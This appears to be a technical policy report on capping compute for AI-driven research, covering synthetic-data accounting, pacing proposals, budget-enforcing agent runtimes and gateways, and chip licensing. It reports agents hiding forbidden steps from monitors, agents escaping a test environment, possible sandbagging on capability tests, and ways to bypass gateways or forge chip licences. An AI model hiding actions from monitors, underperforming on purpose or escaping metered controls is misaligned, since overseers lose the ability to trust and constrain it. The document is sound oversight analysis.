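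Small experiments are hard to account for under any boundary if the rule applies to each run separately. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, each trial could use eight H100s for ten minutes, which is about 1.9 × 10^18 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations, over 50,000 times as much, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Ning and colleagues ran 1,197 trials in their three main searches and kept 45 of the changes, so an account that listed only the successful versions would omit 96 percent of the trials. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fixed time limit on each experiment as the main safeguard in such loops. The limit stops one failed experiment from using too much compute, but an agent can still run any number of experiments, so the budget needs a running total.

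### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Both techniques move computation out of the run that produces the final model, and most counting rules apply to that run.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the problem in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities while using about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. A full count would include the compute used to train both models and to generate the teacher outputs that the student learned from. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as its pre-training, a share that Epoch AI considers unusually high. The EU's AI Act counts compute used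 to generate synthetic data, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Neither fully covers reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning and can need a lot of compute.

A budget can omit more computation than it counts. Suppose the research loop has a 100-billion-parameter teacher model generate 200 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter student model trains on them once. Generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 operations and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^22, so a budget that counted only the student's training would include 23 percent of the total.

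Deciding how to count the teacher's own training is harder. If that training took 10^24 operations and the teacher then wrote data for ten students, adding the full amount to each student's total would count the same work ten times, but leaving it out would omit much of the computation that made the students capable. For a budget that covers an activity over a period, the best rule is probably to count every operation once, when the chips execute it. This rule also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data that developers then throw away. But for a threshold meant to identify capable models, it makes sense to add the teacher's training to every student's total.

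If a budget counts computation when it runs, the operator could still generate a large stock of data before the budget period starts, or buy data from someone whose chips are outside the budget. The count would therefore need to be supplemented by a rule about data sources. Chen and colleagues barred their agents from using data from stronger models and used the monitoring models to check the code for violations. They detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 recorded attempts and excluded those results. Some agents had tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. The figure omits any cheating the monitors missed, and a company would have far more to gain from cheating than the agents did.

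### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026, a week after the open letter on pacing, a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal that largely avoids having to define capability research. The US government would require each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference, meaning running existing models for outside customers. At least 25 percent would go to safety research that the company publishes, or to outside safety organisations. About 5 percent would remain for capability research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that carry them out. These percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them based on how quickly measured capabilities rose.

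If the example site were the company's whole stock of chips, 7,000 would serve customers, 2,500 would do published safety research and 500 would be left. The research loop uses 1,000, so the company would have to halve the loop or publish its results as safety work. At 40 percent utilisation, 500 chips perform about 5.2 × 10^23 operations in 30 days.

These minimums place the burden of proof on the operator, which has to show that 70 percent of its compute went to customers. Any compute it cannot show went to them counts against it. Under a cap on research, a verifier would instead have to find research that the operator had labelled as something else.

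Under the proposal, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or anything else saved from external inference. Otherwise, a company could have an outside firm pose as a customer, produce millions of graded attempts at a task and sell them back as training data. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce this, but would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. Re-running a sample of the declared outputs could confirm that the model produced them, but the auditors would still have to establish who the customers were and what happened to the data.

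The proposal would require companies to publish their safety research instead of having a regulator decide what counts as safety. The AI Futures Project considers the line between safety and capability research too unclear for a regulator to enforce, particularly when the company knows far more about the work. If a company has to publish its code and results, any capability research it labels as safety also helps its competitors, while the company alone pays for the chips. The safety share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capability research, and would rise to 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

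However, a company that must publish everything will avoid using its best models and code in safety experiments, which makes those experiments less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal would allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask the auditors for others. In the proposal's modelling, the safety research is still assumed to help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That brings the effective total for capability research at the example site to 1,000 chips, the size of the original loop.

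Whether a company meets a floor also depends on the unit of measurement. If inference runs at 20 percent utilisation and research at 40, the 7,000 chips serving customers perform about 54 percent of the site's operations, so a company could meet a 70 percent floor in chip-hours but miss it in operations. The remainder is a share of the company's compute, so it grows as the company does. With 20,000 chips, 5 percent would be enough for the whole research loop.

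Measurement error is probably a more serious problem. If the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hoped to achieve is a share of all the company's compute, it is larger than the 5 percent left for capability research. The company could then double its capability research without the auditors being sure that anything was wrong.

It is also unclear how much a company could achieve with 5 percent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained o1 to reason with less than 10 percent of the compute it had used to pre-train GPT-4o. At its strongest setting, o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. The compute figures are guesses, and o1 also benefited from thinking for longer, but a company with little research compute would presumably spend it on whatever gives the largest gains. ChinaTalk argues that American companies could give up a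 large share of their compute and lose less ground to China than one might expect, because each improvement needs several times more compute than the last. If so, the floors would also slow development by less than the percentages suggest.

The AI Futures Project worked out these ideas in under a week, calls them tentative and raises several objections to them. A constant share would add most of its extra time while capabilities are relatively low, but the group thinks the time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A company might also train its models to do badly on capability tests to avoid a stricter allocation. The floors also don't reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design, or for withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. The group would ideally limit each company's risk directly, as estimated by independent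 assessors, but it thinks the floors are easier to check and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

### The nine-month rule

Under the AI Futures Project's alternative, companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least a set time earlier, perhaps nine months. The amount of compute would not matter. The group's modelling projects that, compared with the floors, progress would be faster at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones, which is closer to what the group wants. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. The public would probably have access to a new model before the company could use it for AI research.

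Self-evaluation makes the rule difficult to write. In reinforcement learning, the model that produces the attempts is necessarily new. When researchers run a benchmark on a fresh checkpoint, they are studying a new model. A literal ban on new models in AI research might cover both cases, so the rule would have to separate the model under study from the models used to study it. In Chen and colleagues' loop, it would then apply to Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the methods and checked the code, but not to the small models in training. It would also apply to a new model that grades another model's attempts. The rule must also define a model's date, because a company could fine-tune an old model on new data. Counting from the last change to the weights would prevent this, but even a minor correction would then make the model unusable for nine months.

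The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counted as AI research, which brings back the problem of stated purpose that the floors mostly avoid. The rule also doesn't limit how much compute a company uses, since the example company could run an old model on all 10,000 chips.

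### Waiting for a threshold

IFP would not impose either measure yet. Its version of pacing would shift compute away from risky kinds of research only after a company crossed a threshold, and even then development might be much faster than today. For now, IFP asks the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draft guidelines, including thresholds, required levels of human oversight and a suitable division of resources between capability research and safety work.

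The AI Futures Project and IFP disagree largely about when to act and how much harm acting too early would do. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. Some members would start aggressive pacing immediately, and all want a moderate trial now. IFP gives more weight to the economic and scientific benefits that a slowdown might delay, and wants measures that are worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small.

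IFP's approach does less harm if the danger never materialises, but the thresholds do not exist yet, and measuring whether a company has crossed one could be contentious. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its recent models improved faster than the earlier trend, but independent measurements up to August 2026 showed no acceleration, as IFP notes. A condition based on particular research activities also needs finer categories than the floors do. IFP recommends that companies publish how they divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial inference, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. It opposes making this compulsory. If disclosure stays voluntary and nobody checks the figures, regulators may have no reliable way to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold.

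### Verifying limits on research

A stricter approach would prohibit some AI research altogether. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 possible mechanisms for governments to check compliance with such a prohibition. Its framework is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would keep restrictions as narrow as possible so that safe, specialised AI could continue. Scher deliberately leaves open which research the prohibition would cover. This makes the catalogue useful for many policies, but it postpones the hardest part of automated checking, which is defining what a classifier should look for.

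The small size of many experiments is a serious obstacle. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations in total, for around half of the innovations. Eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation would execute that many operations in under four days. Eight chips are less than a thousandth of those at the example site, far too few to show up in a check of whether 70 percent of the compute went to customers. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size around the world.

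For companies that submit to inspection, the paper favours automatically checking content over counting operations. One AI system would read a company's code and experiment logs and report only whether it had found prohibited research, without showing the inspectors any secrets. Classifiers would look for such research in the prompts and outputs of models in use. They would catch outside customers who use a model to do AI research, which the floors miss. But they would also monitor everyone's requests, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for surveillance or political repression. The inspectors would also need assurance that the checks had covered every workload and that nobody had disguised one to evade them.

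Reviewing the training data might reveal forbidden synthetic data, but Scher thinks the methods for proving what data a model was trained on are not ready for use. Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that the declared compute and research do not explain. Nobody can yet accurately predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, so an unexpected result would only be a reason to investigate further.

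Scher sees more promise in examining large training runs for new methods. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers who make a discovery on a few hidden chips still need a big cluster to test it properly and benefit from it. Inspectors who monitor the big clusters could catch the new method then, even if they had missed the experiments that produced it. They would not catch it in a secret data centre large enough to do the training itself, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem in verifying any of these restrictions.

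## Limiting an AI agent while it runs

A budget for automated research takes effect only when a program refuses work that would exceed it. Engineers wrote most of the software for this to control spending, so it counts tokens, calls and dollars instead of computational operations. The same accounting would work for any unit a program can measure.

### How agents overspend

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system of four research agents that an engineering team set up in late 2025. Two of the agents began repeatedly asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The bill came to $47,000. The system had no budget, no stopping condition and no live record of its costs.

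Other teams have made similar mistakes. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public bug reports of 21 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and confirmed 63 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overspent in real use. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Khan sorted these cases by cause, along with 47 other reports, most of which are requests for a spending limit or acknowledgements that the framework lacks one.

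| Cause | Reports | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Unchecked growth of the text sent to the model | 13 | 7 |
| Amplification through storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other non-text input | 6 | 2 |

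The counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with the first on the causes (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Khan also chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

In one report, a component that observes an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. An operator that monitors its research loop with other models therefore has to count the monitoring tokens against a budget too.

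### Reserving the cost before the step

The simplest control is a running total that a program checks after each call. It stops an endless loop, but always lets through the call that breaks the budget. Khan tested five common set-ups on a task that kept retrying, with a cap of two cents. Three limited the number of steps, and two added up the money spent after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while a program that refused calls in advance stayed within the cap every time. The model's randomness was set to zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and give little more evidence than a single run. But the program that refused calls in advance also never overspent in 160 runs at several levels of randomness. Step limits were the worst substitute for a budget. On another model, one let an agent spend 1,395 percent of the cap.

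To refuse a step in advance, the program has to know the most it could cost. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, gives a detailed procedure. Agent libOS is a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages processes, giving each one an identity, permissions and a budget. For every step that reaches an outside model or tool, it does the following:

1. It works out exactly what the agent has requested, whether the agent has permission, and whether the maximum cost fits within the remaining budget.
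2. It records the planned operation and reserves its maximum cost. Both happen in one database transaction, which either succeeds completely or changes nothing.
3. It checks the permissions again, in case they have changed, and dispatches the request.
4. It records whether the operation succeeded, failed or ended in an unknown state.
5. It charges the measured cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

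A budget does not replace permission. An agent with half its tokens left still cannot open a file that its task does not cover.

The reservation matters most when several agents share a budget. If a runtime checks the balance without reserving anything, two agents can both be allowed to spend the same tokens. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units (0.06 cents) and made calls costing 23 units each. In all 30 runs, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so they all went ahead and spent 69 units in total. Khan then added a lock, so that only one sub-agent at a time could check the balance and reserve units, in a single step. The first sub-agent reserved an estimated maximum of 31 units, which left 29, so the program refused the other two.

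Khan's own solution uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can forbid copying a value. If a programmer writes code in which two sub-agents spend the same budget, the program does not compile, so the limit doesn't depend on the programmer remembering to lock a shared counter. A correctly locked counter enforced budgets just as well in the tests, and four lines of Python were enough for a single agent.

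### When the outcome is unknown

A connection may fail after the runtime has sent a request but before the answer arrives. The model may have done all of the work, some of it or none. If Agent libOS has no better measurement, it counts all the reserved tokens as used. It releases them only with proof that the operation never began, and a timeout, a missing reply or a crash is not proof. It also does not simply resend the request after a restart, because the operation might then run twice. If the provider issues receipts and the operator has installed a way to query them, the runtime can use a receipt to find out what happened.

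This rule can waste much of an agent's budget. Suppose the runtime reserves 30,000 tokens for a call, the model uses 8,000, and the connection fails before the provider reports the usage. The runtime then deducts all 30,000 from the agent's budget, 22,000 more than the model used. On an unreliable network, the agent might exhaust its budget after doing little work. But if the runtime deducted nothing for interrupted calls, an agent could exceed its budget simply because its calls often failed.

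In Zhang's tests of the whole runtime, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorised actions (0 of 119) and wrongly refused none (0 of 119). Zhang presents these figures as describing the tested set-up, not as rates other users should expect.

### The cost of a single model call

A language model produces its answer one token at a time until it generates a signal to stop, so nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. Providers usually report the total number of tokens only when the call ends. Some now send running counts, but Ye and Tan note that customers still lack a reliable way to cancel a call partway and keep the partial answer. A monitor that checks usage between calls can therefore prevent the next call but not limit the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

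A cap on output length lets the runtime calculate the maximum number of tokens a call can use. The customer includes the cap in the request, and the provider stops generating when the output reaches it. Before sending the request, the runtime counts the input tokens, adds the cap, and reserves the total. For example, a call with 22,000 input tokens and an output cap of 8,000 can use at most 30,000 tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, with a small margin for counting errors.

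If the cap is too low, the answer is cut off, and the agent may have to pay for another attempt. If it is high, the runtime reserves far more than most calls use. Khan's default method also overestimates the input, and reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average (median 2.5). Counting the input with the provider's own tool almost eliminated the excess but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

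Over-reservation leaves part of a budget unused. In a trial on a working agent framework, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The system completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more. But the system reserved slightly over 1 cent for each task, more than five times the actual cost, so the remaining budget was too small to reserve for another task.

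Reasoning models produce hidden text before they answer, and Khan reports that some providers charge for this text even when it exceeds the output cap. For such models, Khan recommends the providers' own reasoning controls as the main limit and reservations as a second safeguard. Chen and colleagues assume that the provider respects the cap. If a call costs more than its reservation, their system ends the task, and the guarantee no longer applies to that task. A company that runs its own models can enforce the cap itself, because its servers can stop generation after any token, including hidden ones.

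### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A single limit is rarely enough. An agent can stay within a token budget while switching to a larger model, or within a dollar budget while running for a week. Ye and Tan therefore combine several limits in an Agent Contract. One contract might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of spending. It also sets a time limit, lists the tools the agent may use, and defines success. The contract ends as soon as the agent reaches any one limit.

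Agents often delegate work to other agents, so the contract also needs a rule for dividing budgets. Ye and Tan call theirs a conservation law. For each resource, the budgets that a parent hands out may not add up to more than its own:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Here B is the parent's budget and each b is one sub-agent's share. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and surprises. When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent budget returns to the parent's pool.

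Suppose an agent in the research loop has 1,000,000 tokens and gives 200,000 to each of three sub-agents, which analyse the latest experiments. The parent keeps 400,000. The first sub-agent uses 120,000 and returns the remaining 80,000, so the parent now has 480,000 to use or hand out. The second has used 175,000 when it requests a call that could take 30,000. It has only 25,000 left, so the runtime blocks the call.

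The runtime refuses the call even though the call might have used only 24,000 tokens and the parent still has 480,000. It refuses because the call's actual token use cannot be known in advance and the parent's tokens do not belong to the sub-agent. The parent could grant the sub-agent another 5,000 tokens. The sub-agent could also shorten its input or, if the output cap was 8,000 tokens, lower the cap to 3,000 and risk an incomplete answer. Chen and colleagues' system does not silently lower the cap to make a request fit.

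Sub-agents may create their own sub-agents, so Agent libOS counts every charge against the agent that incurred it and all the agents above it. If the third sub-agent starts a helper that uses 10,000 tokens, those tokens count against the helper, the sub-agent and the parent. Creating more agents therefore doesn't increase the total budget, and neither does restoring an agent from a saved copy, because the runtime sets aside the copy's budget from the current parent's.

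An operator can write such a rule into an agent's configuration file. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows a sample file for an agent that reviews code. The file sets a limit of 50,000 tokens and switches on an option called "tighten_only_invariant", which presumably means that later changes may lower the limits but not raise them. The file only declares the limit, so a runtime still has to enforce it.

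Fixed shares protect the other sub-agents if one gets out of control, but they can leave part of the budget unused. When Khan split a budget of 60 units into three shares of 20, the program refused all three calls because each needed a reservation of 31. With a shared, locked budget of 60, one call could go ahead. When Khan raised the total to 100, each share was large enough, and all three sub-agents finished, using 69 units in total.

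Ye and Tan tested their conservation rule on 50 research topics. On each topic, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) shared 100,000 tokens, and their shares never added up to more than the total. This doesn't show that the agents stayed within the total, because the program checked only the shares it handed out. In one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000. If all three agents had exceeded their shares by the same proportion, they could have used 140,000 tokens. The conservation rule limits total token use only if a reservation also keeps each call within its agent's share.

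### Telling an agent its budget and stopping it

An operator can tell the agent how much of its compute budget is left and rely on it to adjust, which Ye and Tan call soft enforcement. The operator can also have a separate program stop the agent, which they call hard enforcement. In soft enforcement, the runtime adds a line to the agent's instructions with the amount used and the total. Ye and Tan cite an earlier method that reduced token use by 68 percent with less than a 5 percent loss of accuracy, but the same research found that models often exceed tight budgets.

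A hard limit works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it may stop an agent one call before the end of a long task and waste all the computation already used. It seems sensible to use both instructions and a hard limit, so that the agent can plan its work and the runtime rarely has to stop it.

In Ye and Tan's largest experiment, one agent wrote programs for 70 coding problems, and a second tested them and asked for corrections. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the agents could see how much they had used. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit, and could not see how much they had used.

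| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract reduced token use by 90 percent, but the token limit probably contributed little. Agents with a contract used an average of 7 percent of their 50,000 tokens, and judging by the variance, few runs came near the limit. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the smaller number of rounds, the information in the instructions, or both. The experiment changed these together, so it cannot separate their effects. The contract group solved five fewer problems. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

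Limits on repetition can also help an agent finish. In a smaller experiment with 24 crisis communication tasks, agents with a quality target and a limit on rounds used 23 percent fewer tokens and produced work of similar quality. One agent without limits never submitted anything, because it kept evaluating its own draft. Similar loops could occur in a research system that spends much of its compute on self-evaluation.

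In a fourth experiment, Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three combinations of time limit and reasoning effort. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70 percent, and 26 percent of attempts ran out of time. With 90 seconds and medium reasoning effort, it solved 86 percent, and 10 percent of attempts ran out of time. Ye and Tan conclude that an operator can trade quality against resources. However, if every timeout counted as a failure, other errors account for 4 percent of attempts in both cases, and the time limit alone could explain the difference.

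### A gateway for every call

Chen and colleagues combine most of these methods in a gateway, a separate program that every model and tool call must pass through. The gateway holds the access keys, so the agent cannot contact a model directly. For each call, the gateway reserves the maximum cost, sends the call, charges the actual cost, and then checks the result before passing it to the agent.

The operator's software divides each task into subtasks before the agent starts. Each subtask receives a one-time budget of roughly the amount that 95 percent of ordinary tasks had needed, plus a margin. An agent cannot renew the budget by restarting the subtask or renaming it. To decide whether a subtask is finished, the software checks the records, for example by looking for an order in the shop's database, instead of accepting the agent's claim.

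The ledger assigns every token to exactly one of five groups: spent, reserved for calls in progress, held by a subtask, not yet allocated, or kept for recovery. The sum always equals the total budget, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each model and type of task. The gateway also enforces these limits on each run:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Model calls | 100 |
| Tool calls | 400 |
| Steps | 100 |
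| Output per model call | 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the model |
| Time per tool call | 120 seconds |
| Total time | 2,100 seconds |
| Tokens kept for recovery | 10% of the total budget |
| Recovery attempts | 3 |

Tool calls need their own limits because many of them use no tokens. An agent could run a database search thousands of times without using any of its token budget.

Chen and colleagues tested the gateway on 127 tasks in areas such as airline bookings, retail and telecommunications. The comparison agent worked through the same subtasks without budgets or a gateway. In normal use, the limits did not reduce the share of tasks completed and barely changed token use. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76 percent of tasks, and the gateway version used 0.2 percent more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gateway version completed 86 percent of tasks, compared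 with 83 percent for the other agent, and used 1.4 percent fewer tokens.

The researchers then simulated an outsider who tries to run up the agent's bill by tampering with the information it receives. The table gives the results with Qwen at the highest intensity of each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Tokens without gateway | Tokens with gateway | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
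| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Repeated tool errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The gateway helped most against oversized tool results, which more than quadrupled the other agent's usual consumption. It could save little on repeated errors because they added little to the bill. With irrelevant text, the limits saved 62,000 tokens per task but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 57 to 43 percent. Even if limits prevent an outsider from running up the bill, the outsider may still be able to exhaust an agent's budget and stop its work.

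The recovery pool prevented much of that damage. When the gateway interrupts a subtask, the agent can use tokens from the pool to resume from the last confirmed state. All subtasks share the pool, and it is never refilled, so an agent cannot gain tokens through repeated interruptions. Across the three disturbances, the agent completed 55 to 64 percent of tasks with recovery and 21 to 31 percent without it. An operator that halts agents at their limits without letting them recover might lose a lot of useful work.

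It is less clear how well the design would suit automated research. The tests used short tasks with known steps, and past runs showed how much computation each should need. The operator of the example loop could still define general subtasks, such as training and testing a candidate, but would find it harder to estimate how much computation they normally need because each experiment is new.

### Work that avoids the enforcement point

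An enforcement point can limit only the work that passes through it. Zhang and Chen et al. both say their guarantees do not cover an agent that bypasses the runtime or gateway. Khan's compiler cannot control code outside the program it checks. When OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, a budget that applied only inside it could not have limited what they did outside. Operators therefore have to make the metered route the only one by withholding access keys from agents and blocking other network connections.

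An enforcement point can also fail to limit work because it measures the wrong thing. For example, a runtime may record a whole training job as one short command. With a 100-billion-parameter model, the parent agent's 1,000,000 tokens correspond to about 2 × 10^17 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, a training job on 200 of the site's chips executes about 2.9 × 10^20 operations in an hour, more than 1,400 times as many.

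The scheduler could apply the same procedure using operations as the unit. If a job requests 200 chips for up to six hours, it could execute at most 4.3 × 10^21 operations at the chips' peak rate. The scheduler would reserve that amount and end the job after six hours at the latest. If the chips ran at 40 percent utilisation for the full time, it would count 1.7 × 10^21 operations as used and release the rest. It would also need to know which agent submitted the job, so that it could count those operations against every agent above it.

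Zhang acknowledges that Agent libOS does not protect its records from an administrator with direct access to the database. An operator limiting its own agents may find this acceptable, but an outside verifier would need receipts that the operator cannot forge.

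## Limits enforced by the chip

The administrator of an agent runtime, gateway or scheduler can usually raise its limits or switch it off. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting the limit inside the accelerator, which would slow down or stop after a set amount of work, whatever software it was running. The owner would need someone else's signature to extend the allowance.

### How offline licensing works

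One such proposal, offline licensing, resembles a prepaid electricity meter. The chip holds credit for a certain amount of work and needs a new code when the credit runs out. It is "offline" because the chip needs no constant connection to whoever issues the codes. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the authority, which holds the matching private key, can produce one.
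2. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the authority with the chip's serial number.
3. If the authority agrees to renew, it signs a message containing both numbers and a new allowance, such as 10^21 operations or 30 days of use.
4. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then adds the allowance to its counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero before another licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

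Designs differ in what happens when a chip's allowance runs out. Ansari describes a circuit by James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block that uses up its allowance halts the logic it controls, and the resulting faults make the chip useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on Intel's processors.

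A slowdown gives the operator a chance to save its work, but it does not stop the computation. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips slowed to 1 percent of full speed would still execute about 10^23 operations in 30 days, a tenth of the research loop's budget.

### What the chip has to resist

An operator who could forge a signature, or replace the authority's public key with its own, could issue itself unlimited licences. Petrie's circuit stores the public key in memory that cannot be changed after manufacture. If the private key leaked, however, anyone who had it could license every chip of that generation without limit, and the only remedy would be new hardware.

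An operator might also try to use a genuine licence twice. The serial number prevents the operator from copying the licence to another chip, and the random number prevents the operator from loading it again next month. The counter must keep its value when the chip loses power, or the operator could restore a full allowance by restarting the chip. If the licence covers 30 days rather than a set number of operations, the chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot set back.

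Firmware is a weak point in any design that relies on it. The H100 already checks at start-up that its firmware has a valid signature, using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory. RAND suggests adapting the chip's existing performance counters and adding logic that stops them at a licensed maximum. This would be the cheapest option, but altered firmware could still access those counters. Petrie's blocks instead check licences in dedicated circuits.

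Finally, the owner can attack the chip physically, for instance by cutting or bridging its wires. The chip has thousands of separate blocks, and an attacker would have to defeat many of them. But the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single barrier that a designer could strengthen.

An operator limiting its own agents needs less protection against physical tampering than a verifier checking a company or state that owns its chips. An agent that takes over a cluster might alter software and perhaps firmware, but it normally cannot open a chip and rewire it, as the chip's owner can.

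### Licences for the research loop

A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation uses up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 29 days:

10^21 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

A thousand such licences make up the loop's budget of 10^24. Each would last less than 12 days at the peak rate, so the licence limits how much work the operator does but not how quickly. The authority would also have to specify a number format.

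Each chip enforces only its own quota. If the authority issued one licence to every chip at the example site, the 10,000 chips could together execute 10^25 operations, ten times the budget, without any chip exceeding its quota. The same would happen if it issued ten licences in succession to each of the loop's 1,000 chips. The authority therefore needs a ledger of every licence it has issued against the budget, including licences for chips that the company rents elsewhere.

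Equal quotas also waste part of the budget. A chip running at 55 percent utilisation would use up its licence in 21 days, while one running at 25 percent would have about a third of its allowance left after 30 days, which the faster chip could not use. The authority could reduce this waste by dividing the budget into 10,000 licences for 10^20 operations each and issuing them as chips ran out. A chip that broke down would then leave at most 10^20 operations unused, instead of up to 10^21.

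An operator could accumulate unused licences during quiet months and use them all in one burst, so a licence for a number of operations should also have an expiry date. A licence with only an expiry date would still allow a lot of computation, because a chip running at its peak rate for 30 days executes 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

Even with a perfect ledger, these quotas would not limit research separately from other work. The other 9,000 chips also need licences because they serve customers, and their counters do not record what the work is for. A plain counter can cap the computation of the whole site or a particular group of chips, but the operator can still move research to chips outside that group.

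### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design would let the chip check what kind of work it was doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called FlexHEG. It would seal the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-protected enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could also read part of the accelerator's internal state. The processor could sign statements about the work and block work that broke a rule.

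If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. The chip might still compute, but it could no longer produce statements that a verifier would accept. The designers could also have the circuit blow many microscopic fuses, which would destroy the accelerator.

Guarantee processors on different chips could authenticate each other and combine their records. A verifier could then receive one signed statement that a model had used fewer than a given number of operations in total, instead of issuing 1,000 separate quotas. The statement would not need to reveal the exact count, the model or the training data.

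The table compares what the two designs could enforce, assuming that both worked as intended.

| Rule | Counter with licences | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10^21 operations on one chip | Yes | Yes |
| At most 10^24 operations on 1,000 chips | Only with the issuer's ledger | Yes, by combining records |
| A limit on the compute used to train any one model | No | Yes |
| Operation only near trusted locations | No | Yes, approximately |
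| Only approved models on certain chips | No | Yes |
| A halt to training when a model passes a capability threshold | No | Only if the model cannot hide its abilities |
| A budget for research alone | No | In part |

A limit per model would do little to constrain the research loop, which could divide its budget among more than 8,000 small training runs. The rule about approved models is more useful. The authority could allow the 9,000 customer chips to run only models that the company had already released, and to train nothing, so the operator could no longer move its training runs to those chips. But the loop's agents also use a lot of inference, and a released model proposing experiments for the company's researchers would look much like the same model helping a customer write code. The guarantee processor would have access to the text going in and out, so it could in principle run a classifier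 on it, but this would raise the same difficulties over purpose and privacy as any other inspection of content.

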